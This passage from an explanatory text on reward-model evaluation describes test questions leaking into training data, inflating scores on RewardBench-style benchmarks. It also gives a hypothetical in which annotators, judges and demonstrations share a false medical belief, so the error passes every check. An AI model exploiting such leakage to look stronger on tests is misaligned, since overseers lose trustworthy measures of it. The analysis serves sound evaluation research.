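Test questions can also leak into training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that a new release of Skywork's training data removed 4,957 preference pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. Li and colleagues found that 326 of the 1,247 pairs in VL-RewardBench overlapped with RLAIF-V, a popular training set. Models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored about 80 per cent on those pairs, compared with 60 to 64 per cent for models that had not seen them. The fine-tuned models had no lead on the remaining pairs.

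The best protection is to fix every choice before looking at the test labels. When that isn't practical, researchers can make the choices on one labelled set and report results on another. Li and colleagues did this by treating Multimodal RewardBench as development data and testing whether the method transferred to two other benchmarks.

### Silent failure

An error can pass every check if the annotators, the judges and the people who wrote the demonstrations all share it. Suppose they all believe that ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets. The reward model learns to prefer the fluent but wrong reply C to the careful reply A, and a benchmark labelled by the same annotators counts this as correct. Rewording C doesn't change its score. The judges all choose C, in either order and under every rubric, and PPAC builds its ranking from demonstrations that give the same bad advice.

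An anchor set can reveal the error only if the expert knows the fact and the sample includes a question that depends on it. If the error affects 0.1 per cent of replies, a random sample of 400 has a 67 per cent chance of containing no cases. The developer could take more samples from areas where mistakes are dangerous, but would first have to suspect those areas. If the experts share the mistaken belief, more of their labels won't help. Blood-pressure readings from people who followed the advice could expose the error if someone collected them.
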